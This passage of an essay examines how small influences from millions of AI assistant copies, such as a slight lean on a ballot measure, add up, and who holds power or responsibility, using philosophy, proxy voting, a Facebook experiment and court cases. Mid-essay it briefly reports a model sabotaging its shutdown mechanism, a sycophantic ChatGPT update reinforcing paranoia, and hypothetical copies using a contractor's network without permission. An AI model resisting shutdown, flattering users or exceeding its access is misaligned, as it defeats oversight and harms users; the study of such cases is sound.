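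The comparison isn't exact, because the 1,000 turns all hurt the same victim, while the developer affects each of ten million people slightly. This makes the developer more like the Single Torturer, whose guilt people dispute. But votes are counted together, so the small effects combine into a result that everyone can notice. Other small effects may never combine. Suppose an assistant's answers each take two seconds longer to read than they need to. At six billion messages a day, its users would together lose about 380 years of reading time every day.

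Parfit would count that loss. In one of his examples, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus delays a thousand other people by two seconds each, and Parfit thinks this can be wrong even though each delay is trivial. Someone who denies that trivial losses to different people add up could dismiss the wasted reading time and still object to the slanted ballot advice. But the lost time may still add up for each person, since a user who sends five messages a day would lose about an hour a year.

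If each copy is a separate agent, the excuse that others will act anyway has more force. A copy that declines to discuss the ballot measure doesn't change the other 9,999,999 conversations. On Kagan's view, the copy should weigh an expected thousandth of a vote against the help that the voter would lose, and the help may well be worth more. On Parfit's stricter principle, if enough copies act alike to cause a harm together, each can be acting wrongly, provided that it knows the facts and believes that enough others will do the same. A copy has unusually good grounds for that belief, since the others have the same weights. But if the lean is an accident that no copy can detect, Parfit's conditions aren't met.

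Many cases fall between these two. A copy's reasons for discussing ballot measures in general will probably recur in millions of conversations, whereas a reason that depends on one voter's unusual question may not. The excuse is weaker when more of the other choices would change along with this one. How many would change depends on whether the copies count as one agent and how they should reason about each other.

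Competing developers can still use the excuse. Suppose two companies' assistants each shift enough votes on their own to pass the same measure. Each company can truthfully say that the measure would have passed anyway, just as X and Y can each point to the other's bullet. If all that counts is the difference each company made, neither is to blame for the result. Parfit would hold both responsible for what they did together, at least if each knew what the other was doing.

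### Small benefits

If small harms count, so do small benefits. Parfit concludes that everyone with a pint of water ought to pour it into the cart if they believe enough others will, even though no single pint would make a noticeable difference. Suppose clear answers about where and when to vote raise each of ten million people's chance of voting by 0.1 percentage points, so that on average 10,000 more people vote. A developer who made every copy refuse all election questions, to avoid any risk of a slant, would also lose those 10,000 additional voters.

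Benefits, like harms, can be superfluous. Parfit holds that people have no moral reason to join a group that is already too large, as when another pint would only make the cart overflow. If every voter has already received the right address from the election office, an assistant that repeats it adds nothing. A fourth warning in an answer that already contains three also adds nothing, and it wastes the reader's time.

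It is less clear whether a benefit spread over many people matters as much as the same benefit given to one. Barnett compares giving a full pint to one traveler with giving a drop to each of 10,000. Many people would feel that the pint matters more, even if both relieve the same amount of suffering. The staircase makes this view hard to defend. Suppose the travelers stand in alphabetical order, from Aaron at the top to Zoe at the bottom, and each step down means a canteen with one drop less. If Zoe moves to the top and everyone else moves down a step, she gains a lot and the others lose a drop each. On the view that the pint matters more, this arrangement should be better, but it gives the same canteens to the same number of people.

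Barnett considers a possible answer from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Roughly, a weak claim counts against a strong one only if the person with the weak claim could permissibly satisfy it instead of the strong one. A traveler couldn't justify keeping one drop if that meant Zoe went without a pint, so the other travelers' claims don't count against hers, however many there are.

This disagreement matters when an assistant helps nearly everyone a little and harms a few people badly. Suppose it saves a billion users one minute each, but its advice causes a serious injury to one user in a million. Someone who adds everything up has to weigh about 1,900 years of saved time against 1,000 injuries. On Voorhoeve's view, the saved minutes don't count against the injuries, because nobody could justify saving themselves a minute by leaving another person to be seriously hurt.

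## Whose power the combined effect is

The developer in the ballot example can move an expected 10,000 votes with one change to the weights, while each copy moves a thousandth of a vote. Whether either has power over the election depends on what power means, which political theorists have never agreed on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* says that many theorists regard power as an essentially contested concept, though some disagree.

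### Four accounts of power

The American political scientist Robert Dahl suggested in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that people have power over others to the extent that they can get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A police officer who makes all the drivers turn left has power over them, but a bystander who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway. Dahl measured power as the probability of a response if someone acts, minus its probability if they don't. If a professor's threat to fail a student raises the chance that he will read a book over the holidays from 1% to 99%, the professor's power in this matter is 0.98.

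In the ballot example, the measure is 0.001 for each voter. If the response is the election result instead of a single vote, the measure is close to 0.5 in an even race among coin-flip voters, because the lean nearly determines who wins. With the 6-point uncertainty of real elections, it is 0.007.

Dahl saw no valid way to combine the number of people affected, the range of their actions affected and the change in the probability of those actions into a single measure of power. A professor may be able to bring ten students to a Friday exam, and the police may be able to stop half the students who park nearby from overstaying, but it isn't clear which has more power. A ballot mostly avoids this problem because everyone chooses between the same two options and every vote counts equally. An assistant's slight effects on people's diets, friendships and purchases can't be added up in the same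 way.

Dahl's measure of power doesn't depend on intent, so an accidental lean counts. But Dahl also required some connection between whoever has power and whoever is subject to it. A copy that talks with one voter therefore has no power over a voter who talks with another copy, however similar the conversations are. The developer is connected to all ten million voters through the copies.

Researchers can easily mistake agreement for power. Dahl gave the example of a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. In the voting records, this "chameleon" looks as powerful as anyone, although he influences nobody. Similarly, if an assistant advises people to vote yes when they already plan to, their votes will match its advice almost perfectly even though it has no power over them.

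The British political theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that power can also work by shaping what people want, so that they never feel any conflict. This fits voters who come to favor a measure without noticing any pressure. But Lukes originally defined exercising power over people as affecting them against their interests. By that definition, the lean is an exercise of power over the voters if the measure harms them, but not if it benefits them. An observer would have to judge whether the measure benefits the voters before applying the definition, and that is part of what the voters are deciding. Lukes later accepted that power can serve people's interests and can go unused.

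The British theorist Peter Morriss treated power as an ability that people keep even when they aren't using it. He also distinguished affecting something from bringing it about. A developer who doesn't know that its model leans toward one side affects the vote, but can't yet use the lean to bring about a result. Morriss also separated what people can do in general from what they can do in their actual circumstances. If retraining takes a month, a developer who discovers a lean a week before the vote can't retrain the model in time, though standing instructions might still reduce the lean.

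The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit understands *domination* as an unchecked capacity to interfere in other people's choices. On his view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. Theorists disagree about whether merely having such power is enough for domination (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

Pettit could therefore object to a developer who can secretly slant a model, even if the model has no lean and no votes have changed. He might worry less about a model that does lean if outside auditors test it and a regulator can order corrections. It is less clear whether the lean in the ballot example counts as interference. Pettit counts manipulation as interference but not honest argument, and a truthful answer that gives one side first and words it more warmly resembles both.

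The accounts disagree most about leans that nobody knows of and about power that nobody uses:

| Situation | Dahl | Lukes in 1974 | Morriss | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lean that nobody knows of | Power | Power if it harms voters and the developer could have found it | Influence, but not yet power to steer the vote | Domination if the developer could interfere unchecked |
| A lean chosen for its effect | The same amount of power | Power if it harms voters | Power in use | Domination if unchecked, and perhaps interference |
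| No lean, but the developer could add one | Power, though voting data would not show it | No exercise of power | Unused power | Domination if unchecked |

### Three leans with the same total

Suppose the same 0.1-point lean occurs in three cases. In the first, nobody knows about it. In the second, the developer knows and leaves it in place. In the third, the developer chose it to help the measure pass. The expected total is 10,000 votes in each case, but the developer's responsibility differs.

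The philosopher Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must be able to make moral judgments and respond to them, have the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and have control over the choice. A well-organized company can meet the first condition because it has procedures for considering objections and changing its decisions. The other two conditions need to be checked case by case.

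If the lean is an accident, the developer controls the weights but doesn't know about the lean. Ignorance is a good excuse only if the developer couldn't reasonably have found out. Lukes discussed a similar case, in which a drug company sells a drug without knowing it is dangerous. He thought it made sense to say that the company exercised power over its customers if it could have discovered the danger but didn't, but not if nobody could have known. A developer can generate many answers about a ballot measure and check them for a slant, so ignorance will often be a weak excuse.

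An AI can acquire a lean that nobody intended. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that had learned from its training rewards to please users, and that encouraged dangerous ideas and reinforced paranoia. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days and traced the problem partly to the weight it had given to user feedback. If OpenAI had kept the update after learning its effects, the flattery would no longer have been just an accident.

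A developer who knows of a lean may have a reasonable excuse for leaving it while they look for a safe repair, since a hasty one could create a larger lean on another subject or make the answers less accurate. A developer who has a safe repair but delays it because the yes side is winning no longer has that excuse, and is close to having chosen the lean.

A developer who chose the lean can adjust it. If polls showed the yes side losing by 100,000 votes, the developer could raise the lean from 0.1 to just over 0.5 percentage points and expect to close the gap. An accidental lean would stay at 0.1 whatever the polls showed. The sociologist Max Weber, quoted in Who Rules America, defined power as the chance of getting one's way even against resistance. An accidental lean gives nobody that chance, even if it moves just as many votes.

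### Who can see, redirect and stop the total

At least six parties might hold this power. They differ in how much of the combined effect they can see and what they can do about it.

| Candidate | Can it see the total? | Can it redirect the total? | Can it stop the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single copy | No, only one conversation | Only its own thousandth of a vote | No |
| The model | No, unless copies share information | Only through what its copies do | Only through what its copies do |
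| The persona | No | Only through the copies that adopt it | Only through the copies that adopt it |
| The developer | It can test for the lean and estimate the votes | Yes, by retraining or standing instructions | Yes, if it runs all the copies |
| An operator | Only within its own product | Within its own product | Within its own product |
| The users | One conversation each, unless they compare | Each can discount the advice | Yes, if enough of them stop asking |

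A *persona* is the character a model adopts in a conversation, usually that of a helpful assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews evidence that personas correspond to patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study it discusses, researchers prompted models to play 275 roles and found that the roles differed mainly in how close they were to the assistant. When a long conversation had led a model to claim to be conscious, pushing its activity back towards the assistant pattern stopped it from making that claim.

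Beckmann and Butlin also altered the stored record of a model's earlier activity in such a conversation, leaving the text unchanged. They asked the model ten times who it was. Before the change it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and afterwards a "language model" every time. The experiments are preliminary, but they suggest that anyone with access to a model's internals can deliberately change its persona. If a political lean belongs to the assistant persona, the lean may also weaken when users draw the model into another character. The persona could then be a better guide to the combined effect than the model as a whole, without having any power of its own.

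An *operator* is a business that builds a product on the model, such as a voter guide. If a tenth of the ten million voters used one operator's guide, and the operator's instructions balanced its answers, the expected total would fall by 1,000 votes. Operators matter more when the developer has published the weights. The developer can then release a repaired version, but it can't replace the copies other people run on their own computers. Each operator has to install the repair, and some may choose not to because they prefer the lean.

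Users who know about the lean can resist it completely in their own conversations. But one voter can't see a 0.1-point lean in a single answer, and the ten million have no easy way to act together. Journalists and auditors can do more than most users, because they can ask the same question thousands of times and publish the results.

List holds people responsible for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they knowingly operated, authorized or designed it. The developer designed the model, and its owners and regulators may have authorized its use. A voter who asks a neutral question operates a copy, but without knowing it is part of something that shifts elections. An operator who has seen evidence of the model's political lean and keeps using it bears more responsibility.

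### Whether the copies form a group agent

Organizations can have power that none of their members has alone, so the copies might hold the power as a group. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes three conditions that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set for agency. An agent must have beliefs or other representations of the world, have desires or preferences, and be able to process both and act on them. List and Pettit argue that companies, political parties and universities can meet these conditions as groups. List says in a later article that the pedestrians on a street do not. Even workers who strike together are not automatically a group agent, because each may remain a separate agent who cooperates with the others.

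If a voter shows one copy that its figure for the cost of the ballot measure is out of date, that copy can correct its answer, but the other 9,999,999 will keep using the old figure. If one employee of a company learned of such an error, the company could tell the rest. The copies may each have something like beliefs and goals, but they have no way to revise them together. The developer could later use the conversation to retrain the model, but then the developer would be making the revision, not the copies.

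Pettit (2023) adds further elements of group agency, including a voice that speaks for the group and a capacity for commitment. The copies lack these too. If one copy promises a voter that it will give both sides equal space, the promise doesn't bind the others, which never hear of it.

A group agent would also explain little. Suppose a three-person committee will approve a project only if it is safe and affordable. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is only safe, and the third thinks it is only affordable. One majority finds the project safe and another finds it affordable, so a committee that votes on each condition approves it, although two of its three members think it fails one of them. List thinks such gaps between the views of a group and its members help to show that group agency isn't reducible to individual agency. No such gap appears with copies that don't communicate.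 Anyone who knows how one copy leans and the number of voters can calculate the expected total.

Copies that do communicate are different. In Flint and colleagues' naming game, groups sometimes settled on the opposite word from the one single copies preferred. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies share a task and exchange results, so for twenty minutes they might meet all of List and Pettit's conditions. They turn out to have used a defense contractor's network without permission, and it isn't obvious whether investigators should look for one agent or 18.

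### Whether the model is one agent

The copies might instead be one agent that acts in many places. They have the same dispositions, and a change to the weights changes them all. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously a version of this idea that they call the *model-persona view*, which treats whatever parts of a running model produce a certain persona's behavior as a single mind. The same mind would then be at work in every conversation with the assistant persona.

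Some evidence suggests that models may care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies. But the added sentence also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, which alone might have changed the result.

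The case against treating the copies as a single agent is that they share no memory, plan or awareness of one another. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose arguments Beckmann and Butlin summarize, objects that a model is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation as a copy does, and behaves too differently in different settings to have one coherent character. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generates the 101st token of a conversation, it draws on 64,000 separate links to its processing of the previous 100, but there are usually no links between its conversations with two different voters.

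*This Is So Claude!* (2026) similarly says of personas that repeatedly activating the same disposition doesn't unite the computations into one lasting subject. It also lists six coherent boundaries for an AI "self", including the weights, a single instance, all the instances together and the character. If a model's picture of itself influences what it does, as *The Artificial Self* argues, the choice of boundary could affect how copies behave. A copy that identifies with all the others may give more thought to their combined effect than one that identifies only with its own conversation.

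Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single way of counting that is correct for every purpose. Treating the copies as one disposition repeated ten million times makes sense for predicting the vote. But a shared disposition is a poor basis for blame, because neither the individual copies nor the weights by themselves have any knowledge of the total.

The case for attributing power to the model would be stronger if its copies judged each ballot measure and tilted their answers towards the side they preferred. The same reasons might lead them to favor yes on one measure and no on the next. Copies that can search the web could also read the same polls and all lean harder when their side was behind, without communicating. The combined effect would then respond to resistance, much as it does when a developer chooses the lean. The developer might know nothing about it but could still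 retrain the model.

Punishing a single copy would do little in either case. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as either succeeds, both have to be punished. Deterring AI agents directly therefore requires knowing which of them share goals, which they call "thick" identity. "Thin" identity means knowing which people answer for an AI's actions. In the ballot example, thin identity is fairly easy to establish because everyone knows which company trained the model.

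### The problem of many hands, reversed

Many officials contribute in different ways to a government policy, so it is often difficult to say that any of them is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this *the problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He thought it a mistake simply to blame the person at the top or the whole group. He preferred to ask what each official had caused, and whether they had acted willingly and knowingly.

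The ballot example seems to reverse the problem, because ten million acts produce the result but few people can change those acts. Parfit's reasoning about sets of acts can show that the copies' answers together cause a harm, but not who could have changed them all. By Thompson's criteria, we should look first at the people who set the weights and standing instructions, what they knew, and what they could have changed.

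But many people may have shaped the weights as well. Some choose the training data, others rate the model's answers or design the tests, and managers decide when to release the model. A political lean could come from thousands of small choices by people who never discussed the ballot measure. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the apparent gaps in responsibility for AI reduce to problems of many hands and collective agency. That fits this case well, since the copies add no one new to blame and the difficulty is in assigning responsibility within the company.

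List discusses a disaster of this kind, the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, in addition to any individuals at fault. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that organized groups can bear responsibility that isn't reducible to that of their members. An AI company can be such a group even though the copies of its AI are not.

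List also proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or its legal representatives, could bear responsibility. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that transferring liability to others works only by applying rules for group responsibility that are already justified on other grounds. This disagreement makes little difference to the ballot example, because no copy has access to the total. Even a copy capable of moral judgment would lack the information it needed to answer for 10,000 votes. The company could have obtained that information by testing its model.

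## How human institutions and courts treat many small influences

Governments, investors and courts dealt with the combined effects of small acts long before AI. Five cases closely resemble the ballot example: officials who each apply a rule in their own way, firms that advise thousands of shareholders how to vote, a message that Facebook showed to millions of people on an election day, a farmer's extra wheat, and a pub's contract with a brewery. The last two cases went to court, where judges had to decide when to count an act that is trivial by itself together with others like it.

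### Officials whose routines become the policy

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers, social workers and other front-line officials in effect make the policies they carry out. They have too little time for all their cases, and their rules leave room for judgment, so they invent routines and shortcuts. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which publishes the book, the cumulative effect of these practices can divert a policy from its intended direction and undermine the even-handed treatment citizens expect.

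Suppose a rule lets benefit officials ask for a second proof of address when they doubt a claim. Officials who are short of time may start asking everyone, because that is quicker than judging each case. If a million people apply each year and 3% give up when asked, 30,000 people a year go without a benefit, though no legislator voted to withdraw it and nobody ordered cuts. The officials all adopted the same practice because they worked under the same pressure, much as a model can learn to flatter users because its training rewarded answers that pleased them.

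Officials also differ from one another, and the differences partly cancel. *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) describes three types of front-line official who go wrong: the indifferent, the enforcer and the caregiver. An enforcer who suspects every applicant will tend to reject more claims, and a caregiver who bends the rules for applicants will tend to reject fewer. Suppose 1,000 officials each decide 1,000 claims a year and reject 10% on average, but their individual rates vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. These differences would typically shift the yearly total of 100,000 rejections by only about 950. If one model decided all million claims, and its rejection rate was uncertain by the same 3 points, the total would typically shift by about 30,000.

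The model would at least treat similar applicants alike. Among human officials, an applicant who sees an enforcer gets a harsher decision than a neighbor with the same claim, but may be able to come back another day and see a different official. Starting a new conversation with the model doesn't give a user that chance, because every conversation runs on the same weights.

An official who thinks a routine is wrong can quietly ignore it, complain to a manager, talk to a journalist or resign, though none of these is easy. Resigning may leave clients with a successor who cares less about them, the same worry that tempts Glover's chemist to take the weapons job. Still, officials can disagree individually, and colleagues can check one another where the rules don't settle what to do, which Zacka calls peer-level accountability. Copies of an AI in separate conversations can't see each other's work.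 Even if they could, a copy reviewing another's work would probably miss many of the same mistakes because it has the same weights.

Managers are the other check. The Russell Sage Foundation notes that public managers have found ways over the years to bring front-line work closer to their agencies' goals. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* criticizes Lipsky for paying too little attention to managers' own discretion. The criticism applies even more strongly to AI, because a developer can change every copy's routine in an afternoon, while a manager who wants to change a routine has to win over hundreds of people, many of whom will carry on as before.

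### One recommendation for thousands of shareholder meetings

Pension funds and asset managers own shares in so many companies that studying every shareholder vote would cost too much. Most therefore buy voting recommendations from a proxy adviser, a firm that researches the proposals. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), has more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 meetings around the world, according to *Creating controversy in proxy voting advice* (2026). ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, together control more than 90% of the market. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) adds that their recommendations seem to lean towards outcomes favored by socially responsible investors, a fairly narrow group.

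Investors might vote with ISS because both noticed the same faults in a company, so agreement alone doesn't measure influence. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) avoided this problem by using a cutoff in ISS's voting guidelines. Companies just on either side of the cutoff were nearly alike, but those on one side were more likely to get a negative recommendation. By comparing the two groups, Malenko and Shen estimated that in 2010 and 2011 a negative recommendation reduced support for executives' pay by 25 percentage points.

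That is 250 times the shift in the ballot example, and roughly what would happen if investors with a quarter of the votes voted together as one of Penrose's blocs. It often doesn't change the formal result, because a pay plan that would have received 90% support still passes with 65%. But these votes don't bind companies in the United States. The pressure on a board comes mainly from how many shareholders object, so each lost point can matter even when the plan passes comfortably.

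The proxy adviser ISS chooses its recommendations, but its clients have some influence over them. Shu's *The proxy advisory industry* describes advisers as both influencing investors and responding to them. If an adviser would lose clients by straying from their views, it has less power than the number of votes it appears to move suggests. AI companies also have to keep their users, but users can't leave over a slant in an AI's answers that they haven't noticed.

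*Proxy Advisory Firms* reports critics' complaints that advisers apply one standard to very different companies, use inaccurate data and have conflicts of interest. Defenders reply that institutional investors are sophisticated and free to decide whether and how to use the advice. Malenko and Shen's estimate suggests that many investors did not form a separate judgment, although following an adviser may be sensible for those without time to do better. A voter who asks an assistant about a ballot measure is just as free to decide how to use the answer, but usually has less expertise and no research department.

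Proxy voting is now moving away from uniform advice. In October 2025, Glass Lewis announced that it would stop issuing a single house recommendation by 2027 and instead help clients vote according to their own policies. In December, President Trump ordered federal regulators to review their rules on proxy advisers. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business dropped outside advisers for its US votes and turned to its own AI system.

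Separate voting policies can make investors' votes less uniform, since a church fund and a hedge fund may get opposite advice on the same pay plan. But if many investors replace their advisers with AI systems built on one model, their votes could start moving together again. The reason would also be harder to see, because the answers that 1,500 investors get from their own software aren't published. By contrast, ISS's recommendations often become public, so a company can dispute them before the meeting.

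### Facebook's message to 61 million people

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million users. Most of them saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed up to six friends who had reported voting. A small group saw the encouragement and information about polling places, without the friends. *Social networks and voter turnout* summarizes the results. People whose message showed friends were 2.08% more likely to report voting than people who saw only the information. In public voting records, which the researchers checked for a smaller sample, the difference was 0.39%.

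The effect on what people reported was more than five times the effect on what they did. A company that measured an assistant's influence by asking users how they voted could overestimate it by a similar factor.

If the 0.39% applied to all 61 million people, the message would have brought out about 240,000 voters. Bond and colleagues, who ran the experiment, published a lower estimate of the direct effect in *Nature* in 2012, about 60,000 votes. They estimated that another 280,000 people voted because of the message's effect on their friends. That is more than four additional votes for each direct one, whereas in the earlier illustration of voters persuading one another, it took four changed votes to produce one more. The 280,000 figure is less certain than the 60,000 because it comes from multiplying a tiny effect per friend by a vast number of friendships.

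Other research makes it plausible that some influence spreads from person to person. *Social networks and voter turnout* describes Nickerson's experiment in households with two registered voters. When a campaigner urged one of the two voters in person to vote, 60% of the effect passed to the other. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the Facebook experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting. They had reason to expect a smaller effect, because voters already hear many appeals to vote in a presidential year.

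The message favored no party, so which party it helped depended on who saw it. If 55% of the 340,000 extra voters supported one party, that party gained a net 34,000 votes nationwide. If Facebook had shown the message only to that party's supporters, the gain could have been as large as 187,000, provided that their friends voted the same way. An inspector reading the message would have found nothing partisan in either case. An AI assistant could help one party in the same way if it gave everyone accurate voting information but reminded some groups of the deadline more often.

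Unlike the farmers and officials in the other cases, Facebook had shared control, because one decision sent the message to all its recipients. They could ignore it, but they couldn't tell who else had received it. In both respects the experiment resembles an AI assistant more closely than proxy advice does. The main difference is that Facebook used fixed wording and kept comparison groups, so researchers could attribute votes to the message. Copies of an assistant write a new answer for every user, and there is usually no comparison group of similar voters without the assistant.

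### A farmer's extra wheat

The US Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) is about a small Ohio farm that sold milk, poultry and eggs. A federal law limited wheat production to hold up prices, and it allowed the farmer, Roscoe Filburn, 11.1 acres for the 1941 harvest. He sowed 23 acres and harvested 239 bushels from the excess, for which the penalty was 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11. Filburn argued that Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce between the states didn't cover wheat a farmer grew for his own animals and bread.

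The justices accepted that his wheat might be trivial by itself, but ruled against him because his contribution, "taken together with that of many others similarly situated, is far from trivial." If 100,000 farmers each grew 239 extra bushels, the total would be almost 24 million.

The Court also explained how these small amounts combine. When prices rise, farmers may sell wheat they had meant to keep, which holds prices down. Even a farmer who never sells this wheat buys less from others. The justices had figures for the total from a summary of the wheat trade that both sides had agreed on. The amount of wheat that farmers used at home varied by more than 20% of average production, making it the least stable part of demand.

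No one coordinated the farmers, just as no one coordinated the ten million unconnected friends who favor the ballot measure, and no one could have redirected the farmers' combined surplus. This didn't matter to the Court, which was deciding whether Congress could make the rule. The Court did not find that Filburn had power over the price of wheat, or blame him for what other farmers grew. He owed a penalty on his own 239 bushels. By similar reasoning, a legislature could require every developer to test for political leans because of the leans' combined effect, without first showing that any one developer had done wrong.

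Under the 1941 rules, Congress also exempted farms with 15 acres of wheat or less from the quota, so officials could control most of the supply without inspecting every field.

### A radio speech before a farmers' vote

A less famous passage in the same judgment concerns influence on a referendum. The government had to put the quotas to a vote of wheat farmers and suspend them if more than a third voted no. Twelve days before the vote, the Secretary of Agriculture gave a radio speech urging farmers to approve the quotas. He mentioned that a pending law would increase their loans, but not that it would increase the penalty for growing too much. The quotas passed with 81% of the vote.

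A lower court ruled that the speech had invalidated the vote. The Supreme Court called this a clear error because there was no evidence that the speech had misled a single voter or affected the outcome. The record gave no basis for estimating how many farmers had stopped work to listen at 11:30 a.m. in one of their busiest seasons. The speech would have had to win over more than 14% of all voters to change the result.

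An assistant's lean could easily survive a challenge under this standard. No voter in the ballot example could prove that slightly warmer wording had changed their vote, even though the expected total is 10,000 changed votes. The justices were willing to add up wheat from farms they knew nothing about because they had figures for the whole trade. Someone challenging a lean would need comparable evidence about the whole electorate, such as thousands of test answers and an experiment measuring how such answers affect votes.

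### Where American courts stop adding

Almost anything people do affects commerce if enough people do it, so the reasoning in Wickard could justify federal control of nearly everything. The Supreme Court set a limit in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a federal law against having a gun near a school because this was not an economic activity that could affect commerce through repetition elsewhere. The Court wrote that linking gun possession to commerce would require it to "pile inference upon inference" and would give Congress the general policing power that belongs to the states.

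In a later Fifth Circuit robbery case, a judge warned that if courts could add all robberies together, taking a child's lemonade could be as much a federal crime as any other robbery. The judge wanted to see a rational connection between the acts, such as their effect on one market, before adding them together.

It is still unclear how much evidence of a combined effect the government needs. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court allowed Congress to ban marijuana that patients grew at home for medical use. It asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that such marijuana, taken together, would substantially affect the national market. Alt, Grossman and Shapiro (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, ask the Court to overrule that decision on behalf of an Ohio brewpub owner who wants to make whiskey at home. They are arguing for a client, but they draw a fair contrast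 with *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), where the justices relied on agreed facts about the wheat trade. In *Raich*, the Court didn't require proof that the combined effect was real.

AP's *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court agreed on October 19, 2026, to hear a home-distilling case. It took a similar case brought by a hobbyists' association based in Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice's (2026) question in that case concerns the power to tax, so the justices could decide it without saying anything new about adding up small acts.

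### A pub's contract with a brewery

*Wickard* allows a government to regulate a small contributor because of the total. The European Court of Justice's *Stergios Delimitis v Henninger Bräu AG* (1991) addresses the harder question of when a contributor is responsible for the total. Delimitis rented a pub in Frankfurt from the Henninger brewery and had to buy its beer, at least 132 hectolitres a year. After he ended the contract, the brewery kept 6,032 marks of his deposit for rent, a penalty for buying too little beer, and other costs. He sued to get the money back, arguing that the contract was void because it restricted competition.

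One pub can't keep a new brewery out of Germany. But many German pubs had similar contracts, and the referring court cited an estimate that some 60% of them were tied to a supplier. The European Court of Justice set out a test with two steps:

1. Judges look at all the similar contracts together and ask whether they make it difficult for competitors to enter the market or grow. The answer depends on how many pubs are tied, for how long and for how much beer. It also depends on whether a newcomer could get around the contracts by buying a brewery, opening new pubs or selling through independent wholesalers. If the market is still open, none of the contracts is illegal on this ground.
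2. If the market is hard to enter, judges ask how much this brewery's contracts contribute to the problem. The prohibition applies only to breweries that make an appreciable contribution.

In the second step, the Court counted all of a brewery's contracts together. If it had assessed each contract separately, even the largest brewery could have tied thousands of pubs, because no single pub's contract would have made an appreciable difference. Under the same approach, an AI developer would be judged by the answers all copies of its AI give about the ballot measure, not by a single conversation.

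Under this test, a company also can't excuse itself by showing that the result would have happened anyway. If each of two breweries has tied enough pubs to keep newcomers out by itself, both are responsible, because the Court asks how much each contributes to the total, not whether removing one would open the market. Two AI companies whose assistants each shift enough votes to pass a measure would be in the same position.

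The length of the contracts matters too. A small brewery with very long contracts can do as much to close the market as a larger one that regularly releases its pubs. About five of 100 pubs with 20-year contracts become available to a competitor each year, compared with about 200 of 400 pubs with two-year contracts. In a later judgment about petrol stations (available on BAILII), the Court assessed some of one supplier's contracts separately. It found that those a station could end with a year's notice made up a very small part of the network and did not contribute significantly to closing the market. For an AI model, the equivalent of a contract's length might be how long a lean lasts before the developer corrects it, or how hard it is for users to switch to another assistant that doesn't have their past conversations.

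Delimitis's contract allowed him to buy beer from other European countries. The Court held that such a clause counts only if it gives foreign suppliers a real chance to sell to the pub. A publican who has to take nearly all the beer he can sell from one brewery has little room to buy from anyone else, even if his contract permits it.

Developers can similarly point out that voters are free to consult other sources. That freedom is real in a presidential election, because the news is full of other views. But it may be of little use in a judicial race that no newspaper covers, just as a right to import beer is of little use to a publican who has no room to sell it.

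### Applying these tests to a common lean

The courts added acts together when they affected the same total. Home-grown wheat affected one price, and tied pubs narrowed one market. Ten million votes on a ballot measure also go into one count, so there is a strong case for adding them. An assistant's effects on ballots, phones and recipes have no common total, just as separate robberies don't. Acts can count together even if they come from different sources. Filburn had nothing to do with other wheat farmers, yet the court counted his wheat with theirs. Answers from unrelated models could therefore count together if they shifted the same vote in the same direction. Two copies with identical weights might still have effects that it makes no sense to add.

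Small acts could be counted together without common control, but common control can make the remedy much simpler. To limit wheat, the government had to set a quota for each farm and rely on county committees to apply it. A regulator might be able to remove a lean from all copies of an AI with one order to one company. If the company publishes the model's weights, the remedy is more like the one for wheat, because every business that runs its own copies has to correct them itself.

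The brewery test works best in a concentrated market. Suppose every assistant raises the yes vote among its users by 0.1 percentage points. One company's assistant is used by 60% of the ten million voters, another by 30%, and twenty small ones share the rest equally. The two large assistants add 6,000 and 3,000 yes votes, and each small one adds 50. A regulator who tests only the two large assistants covers 90% of the effect. Covering the last 10% would mean testing all 22 assistants, eleven times as many.

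If 100 assistants shared the voters equally, each would contribute only 100 votes. Under the brewery test, a court might find that none of them made an appreciable contribution, leaving nobody responsible for any of the 10,000 votes. A general rule like the wheat quota would work better in that case, since it can apply to small producers without proof that each one matters. The American market is now much closer to the concentrated case, since about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT.

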